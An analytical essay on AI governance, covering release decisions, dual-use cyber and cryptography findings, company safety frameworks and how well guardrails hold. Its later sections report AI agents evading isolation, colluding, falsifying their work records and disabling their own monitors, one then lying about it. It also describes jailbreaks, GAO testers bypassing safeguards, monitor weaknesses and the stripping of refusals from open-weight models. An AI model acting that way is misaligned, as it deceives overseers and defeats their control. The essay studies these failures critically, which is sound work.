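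Critics also question whether the public has consented to these choices. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that a legitimate process would start by asking the public whether to build a technology meant to replace its labour, and that nobody has asked. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to the principles it trains Claude on, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Altman's defence of agency has a similar weakness. He has said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

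Lovely's standard is very demanding. Nobody voted on the car or the internet, and legislatures could still regulate both afterwards. The standard is much more reasonable for a step that later voters could not undo. Mill thought people could not validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A majority that voted for permanent rule by AI would do something worse, because it would also give away the freedom of people who voted no and of people not yet born.

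### Guardrails for handing over decisions

These objections don't rule out handing over decisions, but they suggest three limits on how people do it.

One option is a right to a human decision, which would let someone refused a mortgage or a benefit by an algorithm have a person decide the case again. European data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but human involvement adds very little if an official simply approves the algorithm's answer. A stronger rule would make the official read the file and record a view before seeing that answer. This would be slow and expensive, and the official might decide worse than the machine. Claimants could fairly take that risk for themselves, but people could not fairly demand a human driver for a car if that put others on the road at greater risk.

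Another limit is that people must stay practised enough to take back control. Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators because they rarely meet them in the air. A hospital that relies on AI diagnosis could likewise have its doctors diagnose a set of old cases without AI every month and compare their results with earlier years. If the doctors got steadily worse, the hospital would have to give them more current cases to diagnose themselves. The exercise would not harm patients because the cases are old, but the hospital would be paying for skills it hopes never to need. A company under pressure to cut costs would probably drop the exercise first, so the law might have to require it.

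Finally, a legislature could list decisions that are reserved for people. Obvious candidates are changing the constitution, convicting someone of a crime, and giving an AI system powers that nobody can withdraw. Amodei has said he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, which suggests another candidate, although he did not say where the line should be. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would let a citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, decide how fast frontier AI should advance.

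A minister can comply with a list of this kind simply by signing every document that an AI system drafts, and the law will record that a human decided. Legislators would therefore need to protect the time and staff people need to reach their own conclusions, which is much harder to write into a statute than a signature requirement. They would also have to revise the list as AI improved, and they might well ask an AI system to draft the revision.

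## Weighing benefit against harm before a model is released

People still decide whether to release a new frontier model, and most of them work for the company that built it. They have to weigh the model's possible benefits to its users against its possible harms to everyone else, usually before either has happened. The company can't remove the dangerous abilities and release the rest, because the dangerous abilities overlap with the useful ones.

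### One skill for attackers and defenders

In computer security, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. Suppose a model reads the program that runs a hospital's infusion pumps and finds that an overlong message can make a pump obey commands hidden in the message. The hospital needs this information to repair the program, but a criminal could use it to hold the hospital to ransom. Policy specialists call such an ability "dual use". The hospital and the criminal might type the same request, so a filter that reads only the request can't tell them apart.

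Even a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in, has a legitimate use. Software makers receive many reports of possible flaws, and an exploit proves that one is real. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that when experts tested the model, it found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

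Attackers benefit sooner than defenders, though, because they need only one flaw. Defenders have to find most of the flaws, write the repairs and get people to install them. A hospital may take months to update pumps that patients are using. The same model could therefore help attackers more in its first few weeks and defenders more a year later.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories expected attacks to become more frequent and more complicated as companies kept building models that could both attack and defend. Some signatories build those models, so they partly determine how long organisations have to prepare.

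### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages, is a harder case than faulty code, which a programmer can correct. When the mathematics has a weakness, everyone has to move to a different method.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work, so halving a 128-bit key to 64 bits would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The researchers also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected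 any system in use, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

HAWK shows the value of looking for weaknesses early, because nobody's bank account depended on it yet. It was one of the new "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, since the world was still choosing its new methods.

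The next discoveries were more worrying. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

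The companies had told the US government, and on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the request came weeks before the public warning. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed the reports.

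The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in the field, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust a cipher because it has survived years of attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

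A pause gives people more time to prepare only while nobody else can make the same discovery. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work, a danger the research itself creates. If the American companies were a year ahead and banks used that year to replace their encryption, a pause could have been worthwhile. But without the findings, banks would have had less reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to replace their own encryption and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Speed matters because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method of attack exists.

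Goldwasser therefore seems right about research, and restricting access to the results meets much of the NSA's concern. But the restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to use the companies' models for the research Goldwasser defends, even though the companies quote her approvingly. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends the company's safeguards to cover new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, which is what an honest cryptographer looks for when testing a cipher.

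### Four ways to decide

In cost-benefit analysis, analysts multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. The method's great merit is that it includes the benefits lost by waiting, such as hospitals being able to repair their pumps sooner. But analysts have to estimate the values and probabilities without a long record of AI disasters to draw on.

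Precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved some way towards this in September 2026 by proposing that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. But withholding a model can be dangerous too. A strict rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both releasing a model that finds flaws and leaving those flaws unrepaired.

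Capability thresholds let a company choose its safeguards before investors are pressing it to release a finished product. But a threshold doesn't measure benefits, and it works only if the tests reveal what the model can do.

Staged release gives vetted defenders early access so they can start repairing flaws, though someone has to choose those defenders. It also lets the company learn how people use the model while it can still stop the release if something goes wrong.

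A company can combine these methods. For example, it might stage the release of a model that crosses a threshold and use a cost-benefit analysis to decide how long each stage lasts.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company has finished a model that is excellent at finding software flaws. Releasing it to everyone would bring 100 units of benefit a month for a year, or 1,200 in total. Release would also have a probability *p* of causing a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm, perhaps an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. The expected value of full release is therefore 1,200 − 10,000*p*.

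The company could instead give the model only to vetted defenders for three months, which would bring 30 units of benefit a month, and then release it to everyone for the remaining nine. The total benefit would be 90 + 900 = 990 units. If the defenders repair so many flaws that the chance of the disaster over the year falls to 0.2%, the expected harm is 20 units, which leaves a net benefit of 970.

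Staged release is better when *p* is above 2.3%, because 1,200 − 10,000*p* is then less than 970. Waiting gives up 210 units of benefit and is worth doing if it reduces the expected harm by more than that.

The result depends heavily on the 0.2% figure, which is based on the assumption that three months of repairs remove nearly all the risk, however dangerous the model is. If the repairs only halve the risk, staged release is worth 990 − 5,000*p*, and it is the better choice only when *p* is above 4.2%.

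| Chance of disaster with full release | Full release | Staged release, risk falls to 0.2% | Staged release, risk halves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 1,150 | 970 | 965 |
| 2.3% | 970 | 970 | 875 |
| 5% | 700 | 970 | 740 |
| 10% | 200 | 970 | 490 |

If the repairs remove only a tenth of the risk, staged release is never the best choice. Full release is better until *p* reaches 12%, and above that the company should not release the model at all. The delay reduces risk only if hospitals install the repairs.

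In reality, nobody knows *p*. Suppose half the company's advisers say 0.5% and the other half say 10%. If the company trusts them equally, it should use the average, 5.25%. Full release is then worth 675, so staged release is better if it cuts the risk to 0.2%. Full release would be worth 180 units more than staging if the optimists are right, but 770 less if the pessimists are. The company can therefore make a sensible choice without knowing *p* precisely. The weakness of this method is that executives with a launch date to meet can choose advisers who will say 0.5%.

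The value of *p* is not fixed either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and protect their models, so building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice". In the example, safeguards that cut *p* from 5% to 1% would make full release worth 400 units more. This is a good reason to spend money on safeguards, but it also makes it easy for a company to persuade itself that its own *p* is low.

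If the harm is irreversible, 10,000 may be far too low. For a disaster that does a million units of harm, even the staged release would do more harm than good on average, since a 0.2% chance of it is an expected loss of 2,000 units and the benefits are only 990. Irreversibility also makes repeated risks much worse. A company that took a 2.3% risk with each of 20 models would have about a 37% chance of at least one disaster, and after an irreversible one it could not apply what it had learned. Waiting leaves a company more choices, because it can release a model next year but can't recall published weights.

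The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose *p* is 1%, the benefits go to the company and its customers, and the harm would fall on hospital patients. Full release is worth 1,100 units and staged release 970, so full release is the better choice under cost-benefit analysis. Compared with staged release, it gives the company and its customers 210 more units of benefit and exposes the patients to 80 more units of expected harm. The company and its customers could compensate the patients and still be better off, but the analysis doesn't require them to.

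Making the company pay for the damage would help, but it can't pay more than it is worth. If it receives all the benefits and can lose at most 2,000 units before going bankrupt, it will prefer full release until *p* reaches 10.7%, which is more than four times the level at which society should want it to wait.

Competition weakens the case for waiting. If a rival has released a similar model and the disaster is now equally likely whatever the company does, staged release loses 210 units for no gain. Each company's reasoning can be correct and still contribute to a market in which no company waits.

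### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, it had said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The revised framework also no longer covers persuasion, which OpenAI instead handles through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

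The revision also simplified the framework. OpenAI explained that a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In computer security, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

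Astra tested this rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company took this precaution before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had meanwhile begun to rewrite the framework and that its new monitoring used about 20% more computing power.

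Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter at first. The 2023 version tied levels of capability to required safeguards and, as quoted by PC Gamer, implied that Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Two months later, it narrowed one of its security standards so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, according to Anthropic's change log for the policy.

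Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause with promises to publish safety roadmaps with detailed goals, and reports that quantify the risk from its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company now relies on "reasonable-to-us arguments" that the benefits exceed the risks, though he thinks dropping a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly.

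That criticism seems right, but the old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always rewrite it. Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026. One tightened the policy by letting the company's oversight trust request outside reviews of the risk reports. In another, Anthropic confirmed that it remains free to pause, but did not commit to doing so.

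The thresholds are getting harder to apply. In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Thresholds are meant to keep a company from having to make such judgements when it has a product ready to sell.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Its September 2025 revision added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI moved persuasion out of its own framework. The revision also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

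Two careful companies can therefore disagree about whether a given danger belongs in a framework. All three companies can also change their own thresholds, so the main effect of setting one is that the company has to explain any change publicly.

### Mythos and Astra

Anthropic used a staged release for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix software flaws before similar models became common.

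OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but let only trusted testers use its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This preserves more of the benefit than withholding the whole model, because a teacher planning lessons, for example, doesn't need those abilities. It works only if the safeguards can keep ordinary users from accessing them.

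Choosing large companies as the first users makes sense, since one repair to a popular browser protects everyone who installs it. But a small firm that makes software for rural clinics may have just as many flaws in its code and no early access. If the early-access stage ends after three months, the firm gets the model on the same day as its attackers. A fairer scheme would reserve some places for small organisations that run essential services, and pay for the help they need to use the model.

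The government can also delay a release without the public knowing. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes delays unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", though it is not entirely clear why officials keep this quiet. Some secrecy is reasonable when the danger is an unrepaired flaw. But outsiders cannot ask whether a delay did more good than harm if they do not know about it.

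### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also keep a model for its own staff indefinitely. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

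The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Still, neither company dismissed the concern in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic's point is important because restricting a model to internal use reduces some risks much more than others. It keeps the model away from criminals who would otherwise buy a subscription. It doesn't remove the risk of theft, and a foreign intelligence service may be especially interested in a model that nobody else has.

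Internal use may even increase the danger from a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A customer's copy might have access to one firm's email, but an internal copy may be able to change the company's own code or help train the next model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) judges catastrophic harm from some forms of misalignment to be less likely in external use than in internal use. This is the company's own assessment, but Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of internal use.

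In a serious incident in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have prevented this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release, starting with isolated computers during research.

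Keeping the model inside the company also loses most of its benefit to the public. In the worked example, suppose internal use brings the public 10 units a month and has a 1% chance of causing the disaster. Internal use would be worth 120 − 100 = 20 units over the year, compared with 970 for the staged release. Companies could recover some of the benefit by selling what the model produces, such as drug designs, without selling access to the model. But they would then decide which diseases to work on, and their staff would have abilities nobody else could match. A few people might use such a lead to seize power, even if the model itself behaves perfectly.

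Internal use therefore makes most sense as a short stage in which staff test and secure a model under strict limits. It makes much less sense for a company to keep using models indefinitely when it considers them too dangerous to release, especially to build stronger ones. Anthropic has acknowledged part of this problem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company said in its October roadmap that policies against releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the pace of AI development.

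## Whether technical guardrails hold

Companies rely mostly on software to keep their models within limits, because no staff could read millions of conversations a day. Engineers train a model to refuse some requests. They also screen what people ask and what the model answers, restrict what an agent can do, and monitor the agent so that they can stop it. Each method misses different things, and several failed in 2026.

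### Training a model to refuse

A chatbot learns to refuse requests in much the same way as it learns to be polite. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate program learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make the answers predicted to be preferred more likely. If people prefer a refusal to instructions for making nerve gas, the chatbot will usually refuse that request and others like it.

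Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works fairly well when people make them openly. But training makes refusal more likely without guaranteeing it, and the model may not refuse an unusual request that differs too much from its training examples.

A "jailbreak" is a request that gets past a model's refusals, and engineers look for jailbreaks before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes testing the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and running new automated attacks on it. Such tests can confirm that known jailbreaks no longer work, but they can't rule out others.

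### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a separate model that scores each request or answer for danger, and the company blocks anything above a chosen score. The company can update a classifier without retraining the main model. Screening answers as well as requests helps, because an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous answer.

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them seek help with an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will stop 950 and miss 50. It will also block about 10,000 harmless requests, which is more than nine in ten of all the requests it blocks. Lowering the cutoff for blocking would catch some of the missing 50 but also block more harmless requests. A better classifier would reduce both errors, but it still couldn't tell a defender's request from an identical one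 sent by an attacker.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) also makes a mathematical argument against relying on filters, based on Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs never break a safety policy and others do, so an automatic check that has to judge arbitrary programs will miss some violations, block some harmless programs, or both.

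This proves less than it seems to, because a cautious checker could reject every program it can't verify. That would let no violations through but would make the system much less useful. McCann also concedes that the theorem doesn't apply to filters, because they judge one output at a time. Filters still face a practical problem because nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough in ordinary language. Engineers can reduce that problem but probably not eliminate it.

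### Limiting actions instead of words

Unlike a filter on text, a limit on an agent's actions can often be enforced without interpreting what the text means. If an agent's payment card has a €200 cap, the bank only has to check whether a payment exceeds it. It doesn't matter how convincing a fraudulent website was or why the agent tried to pay.

Software can check an agent's actions before they happen because a language model can only produce output. When an agent sends an email, the model writes a command, and an ordinary program carries it out. That program can first check whether the agent has permission. McCann wants engineers to build every agent with a single checkpoint that all its actions must pass through. A dangerous answer is harder to stop because once it is on someone's screen, that person can act on it without using the company's software.

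Limits on actions have weaknesses too. An agent with permission to delete old files can delete the wrong ones, and McCann warns that a system with a bad policy will enforce it faithfully. The checkpoint also works only if the agent has no way around it. Agents need many connections to be useful, and each connection may allow something its designers didn't expect.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) suggests widening an agent's permissions gradually as it proves reliable. The agent would at first only make recommendations, and people would keep approving its riskiest actions even after it was allowed to do routine work alone. This seems sensible, but the paper illustrates the scheme with an email agent and doesn't test whether it prevents harm. A good record on small tasks may also be weak evidence of how an agent will behave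 once it has much more access.

### Monitoring with the power to stop

Monitoring is meant to catch harmful behaviour that the agent's permissions allow. A second system examines the agent's actions and often its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down as it works. If something looks wrong, the monitor alerts a person or pauses the agent.

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a break-in made up of ordinary steps. Installing a program, looking up a password and contacting another computer are all routine, but together they may be an attack. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* describes how OpenAI responded after one of its models repeatedly got around the limits set on it. The company suspended access, built monitoring that examines the whole sequence of actions, and added automatic pauses. When OpenAI replayed the earlier failures,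 the new system caught significantly more of them. OpenAI rated the failures it still missed as low severity and returned the model to limited internal use.

Monitoring the chain of thought works only if the written reasoning reveals what the agent is doing. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's tests found that Astra was more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but that its chain of thought was harder to monitor. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra probably does behave better, but fewer flags can also mean that the monitor is missing more, so a low count is weaker evidence when a model is harder to monitor.

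### The GAO's four tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested how well these safeguards stop a persistent user. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used platforms. In spring 2026, investigators posing as ordinary users tried to get help planning an attack. They asked two randomly chosen platforms about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid.

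Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The safeguards responded every time by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It doesn't say which platform produced which plan, and it removed details that could help an attacker.

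According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. Four trials are too few to rank the companies or give a reliable failure rate. Four failures are still informative, because they would happen only about one time in 16 if each platform had an even chance of holding out. The trials measure what a determined person can get, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary request gets through.

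Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems and use several layers of security. ABC News reports that all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. They may well have, and GAO could check by repeating the tests.

It is less clear how much the chatbots helped. GAO acknowledges in its summary that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. An attacker would still have to get the materials, build the device and avoid the police. But saving weeks of research could matter a great deal to someone who lacks patience or expertise.

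A broader test found large differences between companies. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes researchers who posed as people planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings in November and December 2025. On average, the chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time. Perplexity did so in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases. Since the companies sold similar technology at the same time, much of the difference probably comes from how hard each one tried to prevent such help.

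### Is breaking them getting harder?

The best sign of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It reported in December 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, an estimated 40-fold increase. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

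Safeguards that take an expert several hours to bypass will deter someone acting on impulse, but probably not an organised group. This fits the *International AI Safety Report*'s conclusion that safeguards are improving but fallible. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) had already concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse and that safeguards needed continuous development.

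Governments still measure some of these dangers poorly. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails under test* notes that US agreements with the major laboratories to test models before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An attack with a homemade bomb or a rifle could fall outside all three categories. There appear to be no plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism, and a handful of covert tests is a poor substitute for regular measurement.

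### The Hugging Face break-in

A chatbot's safeguards have to resist the user, but an agent may itself try to get around its safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden item as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and many of those that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

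METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined what the agents did next. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

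The agents gained nothing from it, because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scoring program didn't include. They also researched how to tamper with the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. This is worrying because monitoring depends on accurate records.

METR's inquiry had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read an enormous amount of text. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The broad findings are probably sound, since OpenAI's own account agrees with most of them, but the exact figures are less certain.

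OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports the company's view that its usual monitoring would probably have flagged the agents and let OpenAI intervene sooner. That is plausible, but the incident can't confirm it. The incident did test isolation, a limit on actions, which failed because the agents found flaws in the software enforcing it.

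Training had also worked against the guardrails. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own test environment. This in effect taught some agents to get round limits while the company relied on other limits to contain them.

People missed several warnings too. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The evaluations resumed after a pause for repairs in early July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July, a day after another alert. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted by IANS, notes that the agents went from one compromised machine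 to administrator access across several clusters of computers in under 13 hours. At that speed, an alert is of little use unless it can pause the agents automatically.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had weakened the company's monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes how one agent, while repairing a program, switched off automatic alerts to the security team because of an earlier, unrelated instruction not to send messages. Another removed a monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

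The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI didn't consider the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too eager to finish a job, but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

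The explanation matters for predicting what the agents will do next. An agent that misreads instructions may improve with clearer ones, whereas an agent that tends to avoid monitoring may get better at avoiding it. Either way, the agents should not have been able to switch off their own monitors. Banks don't let cashiers turn off the cameras above their tills, however honest the cashiers are. Engineers can apply the same principle by running the monitor on a system the agent has no permission to change.

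Anthropic's agents have also gone beyond their instructions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a publicly developed program. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had allowed Sol to attack only a simulated network, but it had also given Sol live internet access and switched off its cybersecurity classifiers. According to OpenAI, the institute thinks the actions may have happened partly because it hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

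This makes the models look somewhat less disobedient and the guardrails somewhat weaker. A human security tester wouldn't need to be told not to plant malicious code in a stranger's project. If agents need explicit instructions for cases like that, whoever writes them will have to think of every case in advance.

### When anyone can hold the weights

Classifiers, permissions and monitors usually run on the company's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home doesn't have to use any of them. Only the refusal training comes with the download, because it is stored in the model's parameters, but users can remove it by retraining the model.

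Many people want models without guardrails. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers described as "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days. There are probably far fewer users than downloads, since one person or automated system can download the same files many times. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and many of the models may be too weak to do much harm. Still, the figures show that removing refusals is common.

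Open weights benefit defenders. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, other companies' guardrails blocked Hugging Face from analysing the July attack against it, so it switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. This also kept the sensitive data on its own computers. A ban on open weights would have taken that option away.

The risk depends on what the model can do once its refusals are removed. Before publishing the parameters, a developer could test the model without them and withhold it if it proved too dangerous. The developer could also leave some dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that people could misuse. This should work better for specialised knowledge, such as how to grow a particular virus, than for programming, where harmful and useful work require mostly the same skills.

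OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities behind the July attack soon. If OpenAI is right, strict guardrails on the strongest closed models will delay widespread access to those abilities but not prevent it. The delay would still give defenders some time to prepare.

### Seat belts or load-bearing walls

Layers of imperfect guardrails could reduce harm, just as seat belts save many lives even though people still die wearing them. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past refusal training, a classifier for requests and a classifier for answers, and each misses a tenth of such requests. If the misses are unrelated, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through all three.

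But the misses are probably related. The three layers may have been trained on similar examples, so a request that gets past one is more likely to get past the others. If all three miss exactly the same requests, they are no better than one layer, and a tenth of requests get through.

Unlike a seat belt, a guardrail has to stop people who can study it and try again. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Suspending the account after ten attempts would cut that to about 1%, so detecting persistence may be more valuable than adding another filter. Suspension works only if the person can't easily open a new account, and GAO's investigators got their plans even though the platforms' responses included suspensions.

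McCann accepts that layers of guardrails can make many systems safe enough, but objects that each new layer costs more and removes less risk, and that the risk never reaches zero. Where one failure could be severe, McCann wants to start with a strict limit on actions and then add filters. After the Hugging Face break-in, such a limit looks less reliable than the theory suggests, because people have to build it from software, which has flaws.

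Like seat belts, guardrails against most everyday harms are useful even though they sometimes fail. A chatbot that refuses most requests for help with fraud will prevent some fraud, and banks and the police can deal with part of what remains. Many would-be offenders are lazy or impulsive, so a guardrail that stops only them can still prevent a lot of harm.

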